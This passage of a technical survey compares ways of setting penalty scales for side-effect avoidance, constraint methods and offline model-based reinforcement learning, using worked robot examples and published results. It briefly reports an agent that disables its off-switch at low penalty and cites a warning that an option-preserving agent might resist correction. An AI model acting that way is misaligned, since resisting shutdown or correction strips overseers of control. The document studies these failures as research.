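The second reason is that finding a coefficient takes repeated training. Ramirez and colleagues required at least half of a neural network's parameters to be zero. A search over coefficients took seven full training runs to come within one percentage point of that target, whereas a constraint method can do it in one. Its multiplier updates added only 1.6% to the time for a run, and 5.2% in a smaller classification task.

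That classification task also provides the most direct comparison. The model had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and used the same 20 values as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier:

| Measure | Fixed penalty | Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Settings within one point of the 70% target | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
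| Accuracy of the closest acceptable model | 74% | 84% |

The 14 smallest coefficients left the average probability between about 50% and 54%, while the six largest raised it to 75% or more. Only the five smallest step sizes failed, because they raised the multiplier too slowly for it to converge before training ended.

This is good evidence that a multiplier is easier to tune when the target lies between two extremes. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable coefficient between 1 and 2.15. The six largest coefficients did satisfy the requirement, but they overshot it, which reduced accuracy. A penalty meant to enforce a hard ban can't overshoot like this, because no plan has less novelty than one that stays on the whitelist. The experiments also used classifiers, not agents that plan over many steps.

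The third reason is accountability, which matters for hard bans as much as for any other limit. Anyone reading the specification can see that a developer has changed a limit from zero unsafe responses to five, but lowering a penalty coefficient to get slightly more helpful answers looks like routine tuning. With a whitelist, lowering λ from 5 to 3 lets the delivery robot open the door, but a colleague who sees only the new value can't tell that the ban no longer holds.

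Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for preferences that developers are willing to trade against performance. They also exclude from their criticism classical penalty methods, which penalize a solution only for the amount by which it breaks a constraint. A novelty penalty used to enforce a hard ban fits this description, since it is zero for a plan that stays on the whitelist.

### Why not simply choose an enormous penalty?

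A large λ magnifies the errors in a learning agent's estimates. If the penalty for breaking a vase is 1,000 and the robot's estimate of the risk is wrong by one percentage point, its estimate of the plan's value is wrong by 10, as much as the whole reward for a delivery. A planner with a perfect model and unlimited time would not make such errors, so its designer could reasonably choose any λ above the threshold, even a million.

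Thomas and colleagues saw this trade-off in simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over. Raising C reduced violations but slowed the learning of the task. With C set by their formula, the agents achieved rewards similar to or better than those of several rival methods, with a fraction of the violations. Some of the rivals adjusted a Lagrange multiplier, but they also lacked the learned model that let the penalised agent anticipate a fall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. However, an otherwise similar agent with no penalty had more violations.

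Nangue Tasse and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. They varied the reward for entering the lava from 0 to −5. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The penalty the agent estimated itself balanced safety and learning speed well.

Constraint methods have stability problems too. In neural network training, the constraint violation is usually estimated from small batches of data, so the multiplier responds to a noisy estimate and may never settle. In the cosine example, the ordinary multiplier updates don't converge, and Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping to get the correct answer. They reply that a fixed penalty has the same problem with noise, and its coefficient is also hard to choose. That seems right for limits between two extremes, but less convincing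 for a hard ban, where a fairly wide range of coefficients may work.

Another option is to adjust the penalty as evidence comes in. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) raises the predicted cost of an action according to the agent's uncertainty about its model, then adjusts that increase using the costs observed. In the paper's tests, this method produced fewer violations and needed less data than earlier safe-learning methods. Because it relies on observed costs, it can't show in advance how large a penalty a new kind of violation would need.

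Tuning doesn't help if the limit is impossible to meet. The multiplier then keeps rising, and the penalty increasingly outweighs the task. In *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) point out that designers often set limits incorrectly because they can't check them beforehand, and that earlier constraint methods failed to find an acceptable policy in some tasks. Their method adjusts how fast the multiplier changes, aiming for a good compromise between reward and violations when the limit can't be met. It outperformed both a fixed λ and an ordinary multiplier across four simulated control tasks. It is intended for violations that are undesirable but not catastrophic, such as using too much energy. If the designer means a ban literally, the rising multiplier is more useful as a warning. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier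 that never stops growing often means that no solution satisfies the constraint. For a whitelist, that would mean the agent has no permitted plan.

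## How the penalty scale decides which useful actions remain

When λ is too low to act as a ban, its value determines which unlisted plan the robot chooses. In the delivery example, the door plan scores 6 − λ, the crate plan 8 − 3λ and the vase plan 9 − 8λ. The long way round scores 2 whatever λ is. The best plan changes three times as λ rises:

| Penalty scale λ | Best plan | Net reward before the penalty |
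|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Go through the vase | 9 |
| 0.2 to 1 | Shove the crate aside | 8 |
| 1 to 4 | Open the door | 6 |
| Above 4 | Take the long way round | 2 |

A designer who accepts an open door but wants the crate left where it is needs a λ between 1 and 4. If moving the crate is harmless too, any λ above 0.2 protects the vase, and the agent delivers the parcel sooner at lower values in that range.

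The robot switches to a plan with less novelty at the point where the reward it gives up equals λ times the novelty it avoids. Going through the vase earns 1 more than shoving the crate but adds 5 units of novelty, so the robot switches to shoving the crate at λ = 1/5. Shoving the crate earns 2 more than opening the door but adds 2 units, so the robot switches to opening the door at λ = 1. As λ rises, the robot first gives up the novelty that earns the least reward per unit.

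Some reasonable plans don't score highest at any λ. Suppose the door is stiff, so that opening it nets 3.5 instead of 6. Opening it still nets 1.5 more than the long way, with a third of the novelty of shoving the crate. But the crate plan scores higher than the door plan when λ is below 2.25, and the long way scores higher than the door plan when λ is above 1.5. As λ rises, the robot switches from shoving the crate to taking the long way at λ = 2, and never opens the door. A rule capping each trip's novelty at 1 would make it open the door.

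### A vase with the wrong score

The table assumes that the vase has a novelty score of 8. If the score measures mass, as in the first section, and the light vase gets 0.5, the vase plan scores 9 − 0.5λ. No λ makes the door or crate plan score higher than the vase plan, and the long way scores higher only when λ is above 14.

A λ of 3 was a good choice with the correct scores. With the wrong score, the same λ gives the vase plan 7.5 and the door plan 3, so the robot breaks the vase. A designer who notices the damage and raises λ to 6, or even 12, sees no improvement. Above 14 the vase is safe, but the robot also stops opening doors and moving crates.

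Compared with the long way, the vase plan now earns 14 units of extra reward per unit of novelty, the door plan 4 and the crate plan 2. Changing λ moves the cut-off in this ranking but doesn't change the plans' order. If a harmful plan ranks first, the designer has to correct the novelty score.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed a penalty on making states harder to reach in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*. They wanted an agent that would break eggs to make an omelette but would not break a vase to save a few steps. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, however much reward it earned. A penalty can let the agent break the eggs and still deter it from breaking the vase if the omelette is worth much more than the shortcut.

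Their measure compares the agent's current state s_t with a baseline state s′_t:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(C(s′_t; s) − C(s_t; s), 0), summed over all states s

Here |S| is the number of states, and C(x; s) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version, C(x; s) is the highest probability of ever getting there. The penalty at each step is λ times d. Only reductions in reachability count, so making a state easier to reach adds no penalty.

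If two vases are the only things that can change, there are four possible states. Breaking one vase makes two of them unreachable, for a score of 1/2. Breaking the second makes one more unreachable, which raises the score to 3/4. The penalty grows with the damage, as Krakovna and colleagues intended, but each further vase adds only half as much as the one before.

That can make an agent jump from breaking nothing to breaking everything. Suppose 12 vases stand in a corridor, walking round each one takes a minute, and the robot receives the penalty once, at the end. With λ at 10, breaking one vase gains 1 and incurs a penalty of 5. Breaking all 12 gains 12 and incurs a penalty just under 10, so the robot breaks them all. A λ slightly above 2 would protect a vase that stood alone, but protecting 12 takes a λ slightly above 12, and no value makes the robot break only a few.

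In a revised version of the paper, the researchers compared several penalties in small grid worlds, including the one where an agent can push a box into a corner. They tried eight scales from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each world, then reported results for the scale that did best on a hidden measure of safe performance. Relative reachability came close to the best possible result in the box world. A simpler penalty measured only how hard it was to return to the baseline state, so it failed to distinguish a push that left the box recoverable from one that left it stuck. Even at its best scale, it did no better than no penalty.

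The successes show that a suitable scale existed for each world, but the researchers found it with a measure that a real-world designer wouldn't have. Lindner and colleagues count choosing the scale as one of the three practical difficulties of impact penalties, along with choosing the baseline and the deviation measure.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, did report what happened at different scales. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions that can have nothing to do with its task. Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could earn under the i-th function after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises:

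R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves the vase, so the penalty can cover the damage without a list of forbidden changes. The change is divided by what the agent could achieve after doing nothing, so the size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter.

The experiments used five small grid worlds, each with one possible side effect. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score deducted 2 for the side effect. The penalty used 30 auxiliary functions with random rewards, although five turned out to be enough. The penalty scale, λ, was 0.67 by default. In a world where the agent could wedge a crate into a corner, small values of λ led to side effects.

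At the other end, an agent with λ above 1 never reached the goal. Reaching it ended the episode, so the agent could then earn nothing under any auxiliary function. Each Q_i(s, a) was therefore 0, the fraction was 1, and the goal was worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. Because of the division, the upper limit of the useful range was the same λ for any set of random functions, which is convenient for a designer. But the limit depended on how the episodes ended, so it doesn't necessarily apply to robots that keep working after a delivery.

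Another world contained an off-switch that ended the episode before the agent could reach the goal, unless the agent disabled it within two steps. The researchers wanted the agent to leave the switch on. A version that learned without a model of its world did so only when λ was above 1, which also made the goal no longer worth reaching. Below 1, it disabled the switch, so lowering λ moved the agent directly from doing nothing to acting unsafely.

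The score was again at fault, because the learner compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch. If an auxiliary function gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is the paper's 0.996, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actually being off gives 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. A version that simulated several steps of inaction left the switch alone and passed all five tests with the same λ of 0.67.

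### SafeLife

Those worlds had at most one side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns points by creating or removing patterns, and easily disturbs fragile green patterns that don't affect its reward. Some boards also contain spawners, which keep producing new cells at random.

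The researchers trained agents with a very simple penalty. If c_t is the number of cells that differ from the start of the level, leaving out the agent and its goals, the reward at each step becomes:

r_t − λ·(c_{t+1} − c_t)

The agent pays λ when it changes a cell and gets λ back when it restores one. On the task of creating patterns, the averages over 100 test levels were as follows, where 1 is the maximum possible for each measure:

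| λ | Performance, static boards | Damage to green patterns, static boards | Performance, with spawners | Damage to green patterns, with spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – | – |

On static boards, a penalty scale (λ) of 1 reduced damage by 40% and performance by an eighth, which is a fair tradeoff. Raising λ to 1.5 reduced damage further, but the agent usually ran out of time before finishing a level. On boards with spawners, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 reduced performance by a quarter without improving safety, and at 1.5 the agent achieved almost nothing.

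The penalty also caused damage. When the task was to remove patterns on boards with spawners, a λ of 0.5 raised the disruption of the randomly growing patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. Destroying new growth lowered the penalty because it brought the board closer to its starting state. In a navigation task, a λ of only 0.1 reduced the share of levels the agent finished from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

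On the static boards, each λ had only one trained agent, so small differences between rows could be luck in training. The collapse with spawners is too large to dismiss as luck, and it has a clear cause, since the cells kept changing whatever the agent did.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife in 2020. The boards have far too many states for the kind of random reward functions used in the small worlds, so the researchers trained a neural network to compress the agent's view into one number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. They dropped the denominator from the penalty, leaving λ·|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)|.

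On the creation task with spawners, this agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent with no penalty and caused 39% of its side effects. An agent penalized for changed cells usually earned nothing there. The agents were tested on the boards they had trained on. In a removal task on static boards, this agent avoided only about a quarter of the side effects, and the agent penalized for changed cells did much better. On the crowded static boards, the agent penalized for changed cells also caused less damage, but it earned less reward.

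The researchers varied the final penalty scale, λ, on an easy creation task, trying 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. At 0.1, the agent kept 98% of the reward with just over half the side effects. It was more cautious at 0.5, and at 1 and 5 it stopped moving. Because the default, 0.1, was the lowest value tested, the results don't show how far λ can be lowered before side effects increase again.

### Lowering λ until the agent does something useful

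A designer can set λ by starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it in steps until the agent first does something useful. Turner and colleagues drew this conclusion from the crate world and said the method seemed to reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Its advantage is that a mistake in the early steps leaves the robot idle rather than letting it break a vase.

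With the correct scores and the long way closed, the method works well for the delivery robot. As λ falls, the first plan to beat doing nothing is the door plan, because it has the most reward per unit of novelty. The robot does nothing when λ is above 6 and opens the door when λ is just below 6. The vase is in danger only when λ is below 0.2. A designer who starts above 6 and halves λ at each step is certain to try a value between these two thresholds. With the long way open, the robot is never idle, so the designer has to watch for when it first does better than its permitted plan.

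For the method to be safe, the plan at the top of that ranking must be harmless. If the vase scores 0.5, the vase plan earns 18 per unit of novelty. The robot then stays idle when λ is above 18 and breaks the vase at any λ below 18. At λ = 17, a designer who checked only deliveries would be pleased, because the parcel arrives in a minute. To notice the problem, she would have to check for side effects she didn't think of when she wrote the reward, which are the ones the penalty was supposed to cover.

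Even when lowering λ makes a harmless plan best before a harmful one, the range of λ where it stays best can be narrow. Suppose the vase scores 1.6. The door is then the best plan only for λ between 5 and 6. A designer who starts at 9 and halves it gets an idle robot at 9 and a broken vase at 4.5. Smaller steps would reveal the range, but she can't tell from the idle robot's behaviour how small they need to be.

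The ranking can also change after the test, as the goods lift in the previous section showed. The designer can repeat the search for each new building or planner, but a single trial with λ set too low may cause the damage the penalty is meant to prevent. It is therefore safer to search in a simulator, provided that the simulator includes the things that could break.

An agent that has to learn its plan may stay idle even when a good plan is available at its λ, a difficulty the delivery example leaves out. According to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, if λ is too large too early in training, the agent doesn't have time to adapt and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. The paper raised λ slowly from 0.001 to its final value so that the agent could learn its task before the penalty became severe. A designer who takes idleness as proof that λ is too high could choose a lower value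 than necessary. A better procedure is to give each candidate value a separate training run, raise λ gradually to that value, and try a lower value in the next run. This is slow, and the early part of each run gives little protection against side effects.

### Adjusting λ while a language model acts

A more recent method sets λ during use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the auxiliary rewards of attainable utility preservation with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. Let U(s, a) be the agent's own score for an action, q_i(s, a) the score from overseer i, and a₀ a cautious default action. The agent takes the action with the highest value of:

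U(s, a) − λ_t · Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

After each action, the designer observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, and the algorithm updates the scale much as it would a Lagrange multiplier:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η·(ℓ_t − α)

Here α is the average loss that the designer will tolerate, and η is again the step size.

One test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games built to measure unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the options for the agent, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for concerns such as harm and honesty. The default action was the option with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. The results for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, were:

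| Rule | Violations | Average highest λ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

With the loosest target, the method removed about 40% of the violations without visibly reducing reward. The strictest target reduced reward by about a quarter. Rewards varied a lot between runs, so the middle rows show the trade-off only roughly. In a second test, on software tasks, the rate of harm also stayed close to the target.

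The game was a favourable setting because separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted each option's violations before the agent chose. A designer with such a counter, if it were reliable, could simply forbid the options with avoidable violations. The experiment is stronger evidence that the algorithm can reach a target than that overseers can substitute for knowledge of harm.

The agent in the game started with λ at 0, so it had to cause some harm before the penalty took effect. The paper's guarantee shows what this can cost. Let λ̄ be a scale at which the agent always takes the default, and assume the default never causes a loss. After T steps, the average loss is at most:

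α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

If λ̄ is 5 and η is 0.1, starting at λ₀ = 0 adds 0.51 to the bound after 100 steps, which makes the bound nearly worthless. Starting at λ₀ = 5 adds only 0.01. So here too, starting from above gives a better bound, provided the designer knows roughly what λ̄ is.

The algorithm keeps lowering λ after the first useful action becomes available, whereas a designer lowering it by hand would stop there. Suppose the algorithm controls the delivery robot with the correct novelty scores, and the loss is 1 for a broken vase and 0 otherwise. With α at 5% and η at 0.1, each harmless trip lowers λ by 0.005. If λ starts at 3, which is a good value, it falls to 0.2 after 560 trips, and then the robot breaks a vase. This raises λ by 0.095, which 19 harmless trips undo, and then the robot breaks another. It therefore breaks one vase in every 20 trips, which exactly meets its 5% target.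 Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

### Deriving the trade-off from uncertainty about the goal

All these methods treat λ as a setting to tune. *Conservative Agency* loosely interpreted λ as how wrong the designer thinks the reward might be. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, made this more precise. Their agent starts with only a probability distribution over candidate reward functions. A person tells it the true one at some later time, and from then on it does whatever is best under that reward.

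Until then, the agent has to weigh the reward it can expect now against how well it will be able to do once it knows its goal. Write R̄(s) for the average reward of a state over all candidates, and V̄(s) for the average of the best values the agent could achieve from that state under each one. If the person reveals the goal with probability p at each step, the best policy for the waiting period maximises the discounted sum of:

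(1 − p)·R̄(s) + p·V̄(s)

The discount factor for this sum is (1 − p)γ, because the waiting period may end at any step. Dividing by 1 − p doesn't change which policy is best. Nor does subtracting a multiple of V̄(s^∅), the value of the state that doing nothing from the start would have led to, because the agent's choices don't affect it. The result is:

R̄(s) − (p/(1 − p))·(V̄(s^∅) − V̄(s))

This has the form of an impact penalty with λ = p/(1 − p). λ is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. An agent that expects to learn its goal soon should give more weight to keeping its options open.

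The small value for p = 0.01 is a little misleading, because a vase that stays broken incurs the penalty again at every step of the wait. If the breakage lowers V̄ by a fixed amount L, the discounted penalties add up to L·pγ/(1 − (1 − p)γ). With γ = 0.99, this is about 0.91L for an average wait of 10 steps, 0.50L for 100 steps and 0.09L for 1,000. If breaking the vase is worth 1 to the robot and L is 3, the robot should spare the vase when it expects to wait 10 or 100 steps, but not 1,000. An agent that will never learn its true goal has no reason to preserve options and should just maximise the average reward.

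This explains why there is a trade-off, but a designer can't yet use it to set λ. The distribution over candidate goals is hard to specify, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If none of the candidates gives the vase any value, L may be 0, and the vase is no better protected than it was with a bad novelty score. The formula also rewards the agent for gaining abilities, whereas attainable utility preservation penalises both gains and losses. The paper warns that an agent seeking to keep its own options open might prevent people from correcting it. It doesn't derive any existing penalty as a solution, and it calls the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science".

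The researchers compared an agent using attainable utility preservation with an ordinary one in two of the 2019 grid worlds. Both agents pursued the stated reward for 10 steps, after which the researchers calculated how well each could do under goals it had never seen. Over 1,000 random goals, the agent with the penalty did better 78% of the time in the crate world, but only 49% of the time in a world where the side effect was bumping into a person. In both worlds, it did far better when the true goal penalised the side effect, and only slightly worse when the true goal was the exact opposite. These results support the idea that the penalty preserves options, at least in the crate world. They don't test the predicted link between λ and the length of the wait, because the experiment kept λ at 0.01 and always revealed the goal at step 10.

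## Cutting off or discounting unknown transitions in learned world models

Every plan in the delivery example came with a reliable forecast. A robot that learns from old records can't reliably forecast the results of actions that hardly appear in them. Offline reinforcement learning studies agents in this position, which must find a good policy from a fixed dataset of transitions that an earlier policy produced, without trying anything out.

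*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) cuts a plan off at the first transition that the data barely cover, while *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) applies a penalty for the uncertainty and lets the plan continue. Both methods use the dataset in place of a whitelist, and treat a transition as familiar if the agent can predict it well.

### Why a planner finds the errors in its model

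Both methods fit a model of the world to the data and then plan inside that model. The model is usually accurate where data are plentiful but can be badly wrong elsewhere. A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick a plan whose predicted value is too high.

Suppose a robot compares 100 routes that each have a true value of 2. The model's error for each route is random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on average, but the route it rates highest will have a predicted value of about 4.5, and the robot will still get only 2. With 10,000 routes, the highest prediction rises to about 5.9, so searching more routes widens the gap between the predicted and actual value.

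An agent that can act in the world would try the route, earn 2 and correct its model, but an offline agent gets no such correction. Kidambi and colleagues trained simulated robots inside a learned model with no safeguard. For three of the four robots, performance outside the model could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of training.

### Disagreement as a novelty score

To avoid such plans, the agent needs to detect where its model is unreliable. A common method is to train several neural networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Training brings the networks' predictions together where data are plentiful, but where data are scarce, the predictions are less constrained and tend to differ.

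MOReL uses four networks and takes the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

disc(s, a) = the largest value of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖ over all pairs of networks i and j

For example, the networks might predict that a crate will slide 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 metres when the robot pushes it across a familiar floor, a disagreement of 0.1. For an icy floor that never appears in the data, they might predict 0.4, 1.1, 2.0 and 3.4 metres, a disagreement of 3.0.

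MOPO uses a different score. Each of its networks predicts an average outcome and a spread around it, and the score u(s, a) is the largest of these spreads. In principle this measures chance in the world as well as lack of data, so a coin toss would score high however many tosses the agent had seen. A large spread in the benchmark worlds mostly reflects a poor fit, because those worlds contain no chance. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no theoretical guarantee.

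### MOReL: stop at the first unknown action

In the idealised version of MOReL, a detector labels every state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the total variation distance between the model's predicted distribution over next states and the true one is at most α. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. A pair still counts as unknown if the model's prediction is accurate but the agent can't guarantee that it is.

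Kidambi and colleagues then build a pessimistic copy of the model. Known actions keep their predicted outcomes and normal reward. Any unknown action sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. The planner searches for the best policy in this copy.

HALT imposes only a finite penalty, much like the absorbing unsafe state that Thomas and colleagues used, so it doesn't ban unknown actions outright. Suppose the per-step penalty κ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Entering HALT and staying there forever is then worth −100. A known plan that earns 0.5 per step forever is worth 50. Another plan earns 1 per step for 138 steps, takes an unknown action on the last of them, and then stays in HALT. It is worth just over 50, so the planner prefers it, whereas a zero-visit constraint would rule it out.

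The cut-off does remove all predicted reward from beyond the unknown action. The pessimistic copy of the model ends at that action, so a faulty model's overestimates of later reward can't lead the planner to choose it.

### How far the pessimistic value can be from the truth

Let V(π) be a policy's true value and V_p(π) its value in the pessimistic copy. Rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and κ equals R_max. If the agent knows the distribution of starting states, the main theorem gives:

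V(π) − e − (2R_max/(1 − γ))·E[γ^T] ≤ V_p(π) ≤ V(π) + e

with e = 2γ·R_max·α/(1 − γ)²

The hitting time T is the number of steps before the policy first takes an unknown action in the real world. If it never does, T is infinite and the term with T disappears. An error in the starting distribution adds one more term to e.

By design, the pessimistic value can be far below the policy's true value but can exceed it by at most e. A designer can therefore treat it as an approximate lower bound on the true value.

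The floor is useful only if the model is very accurate in the known region. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, values run from −100 to 100. An α of 0.001 makes e about 20, because small errors build up over a long plan.

The hitting-time term reflects how much return may be lost through caution. It is about 181 if the policy takes its first unknown action after 10 steps, 73 after 100 steps and 1.3 after 500. MOReL may therefore miss nearly all of the best policy's advantage if that policy relies on an unrecorded door near the start, but it loses little if the door comes late. More data shrinks α, but the hitting-time term remains as long as the best policy uses actions that the data don't cover. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no offline method can avoid a loss of nearly this size.

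### MOReL in practice

No practical detector can guarantee its accuracy, so the working version labels an action unknown when the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. An imagined run ends at an unknown action with a large negative reward. The researchers set this reward to the lowest reward in the dataset minus an offset, for instance 50 for a one-legged hopper and 100 for a four-legged ant.

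MOReL was tested on four simulated robots that learn to run, with five datasets of a million steps each per robot. It had the best average score on 12 of the 20 datasets, while the next best method led on 5. The other methods' scores came from an earlier paper, so the comparison is not fully controlled. Scores depended heavily on data quality. The simulated ant scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy, but 1,001 with data from random movements.

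The most useful result for choosing between rules is a test of the threshold on the hopper. The threshold is a multiple of the largest disagreement found anywhere in the dataset, so a lower one makes the agent more cautious:

| Threshold | Value in the pessimistic model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
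| No cut-off | 3,656 | 2,810 |

The best policy came from a threshold of 1, which treats an action as known if the networks disagree about it no more than their largest disagreement in the data. With no cut-off, the model overrated the policy by about 850. The strictest cut-off produced a worse policy than using no safeguard. Kidambi and colleagues explain that frequent early endings make the reward change abruptly, which makes learning slow or noisy. This failure differs from that of the idle robots in the previous section, because a good policy may exist inside the known region but the algorithm struggles to find it. The table covers a single task and has no error bars, so it is weak evidence for the exact best threshold.

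In these runs the penalty for unknown actions was 0, and the imagined run ended. This was enough because the hopper earns positive reward for moving forward, and it loses any further reward when the run ends early. The researchers found that the size of the penalty hardly mattered in their tasks as long as it wasn't positive. The size would matter for the delivery robot, which loses 1 for every minute on the way and could gain by ending the run early.

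### MOPO: pay for uncertainty and carry on

MOPO keeps every action available and changes the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

The argument for this form starts with the gap between a policy's predicted and true values. If an agent follows the policy in the learned model for some number of steps and then in the real world, moving the switch one step later changes the total reward only through the error in a single prediction. These changes add up to the whole gap, which equals γ times the discounted sum of one-step errors, each measured by how much it changes the value of what follows.

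The true value function is unknown, but if rewards lie between 0 and r_max, it cannot exceed r_max/(1 − γ). The error at one step is therefore at most this amount times the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. If u(s, a) is an upper bound on that distance and λ = γ·r_max/(1 − γ), then subtracting λ·u(s, a) from the reward at each step ensures that a policy's value in the model never exceeds its true value.

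In theory, λ converts a prediction error into the largest loss of reward that the error could cause, rather than expressing a preference for caution. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ would be 99. Yu and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 5 on the standard benchmark. They had to tune λ because their practical u has different units and is not a true bound.

Write ε(π) for the discounted sum of u that a policy can expect in the model. The policy π̂ that MOPO finds satisfies:

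V(π̂) ≥ the largest value of V(π) − 2λ·ε(π) over all policies π

The factor of 2 appears because MOPO subtracts the penalty from π's return once, and the model may also underrate π by the same amount. Suppose λ is 10, and the delivery robot has plans worth 2, 6 and 8 with total uncertainties of 0, 0.1 and 0.4. Subtracting 2λ times each plan's uncertainty from its worth leaves 2, 4 and 0. MOPO's policy is then worth at least 4, though it may not be the plan worth 6. The policy that collected the data usually has a small ε, so the theorem also suggests that MOPO should do about as well as that policy.

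Yu and colleagues contrast MOPO with MOReL's hard threshold. A MOPO agent can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. If one unfamiliar step has a u of 0.3 and λ is 10, MOPO subtracts 3 from that step's reward and the plan continues. MOReL would discard everything after that step. But MOReL doesn't penalize steps just below its threshold, however many there are, whereas MOPO penalizes each of them.

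MOPO has a second restraint that isn't in its formula. On the benchmark, its imagined runs start from recorded states and last one or five steps, so the planner can't get far enough from the data to produce a long, unrealistic sequence.

### When the penalty earned its keep

To see what the penalty contributed, Yu and colleagues removed it or changed its score. Two of their four tasks were ordinary ones. The other two required new behaviour. In one, the data showed a two-legged "half-cheetah" running, and the new reward was for jumping as it ran. In the other, the data showed an ant running straight ahead, and the new reward was for running at an angle of 30 degrees. The average returns were:

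| Penalty | Half-cheetah, ordinary | Walker, ordinary | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement between networks | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | – | 3,819 | – |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |

The penalty did not change the average on the ordinary half-cheetah task, but on the new tasks it made the difference between success and failure. The −981 is very unstable, with a standard deviation of 5,625, and the older method MOPO builds on averaged 2,971 on the same task without any penalty. The ant result is much more reliable because both versions without a penalty failed.

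The new tasks also show that a graded rule can preserve useful behaviour that isn't in the data. The best jumping run in the data earned 1,809 under the new reward, and MOPO's policy earned more than twice that. A rule that kept the agent to recorded behaviour would have prevented this. But the policy was useful only a short way beyond the data. When the ant had to run at 45 degrees, it averaged 2,571, below the best recorded run. At 60 degrees the ant averaged 841 with huge variation, and at 90 degrees it scored −503.

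MOPO also did badly on some ordinary datasets. On a hopper dataset that included expert runs, it scored 23.7 on a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is an expert, while copying the behaviour in the data scored 111.9. The theorem suggests this shouldn't happen, so either the uncertainty score used in practice or its weight λ was wrong.

### Which of the two works better?

In published results on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.7. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give good reasons not to conclude from these scores that the cut-off is the better rule.

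MOReL's scores come from a later version of the data, which contains better runs for the hopper. The two methods also use different algorithms to improve the policy. MOReL's published code differs from the paper as well. It has no HALT state, uses a significantly different penalty for halting, calculates the threshold in another way, and makes every imagined run last at least four steps, a minimum the paper never mentions. Lu and colleagues conclude that MOReL may have succeeded either because of its pessimistic model or in spite of it.

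They then tuned a MOPO-style penalty. An automatic search chose the uncertainty score, the number of networks, λ and the length of the imagined runs for each dataset. Averaging the scores for each robot gives:

| Simulated robot | MOReL | MOPO | Tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40.3 | 48.5 | 59.9 |
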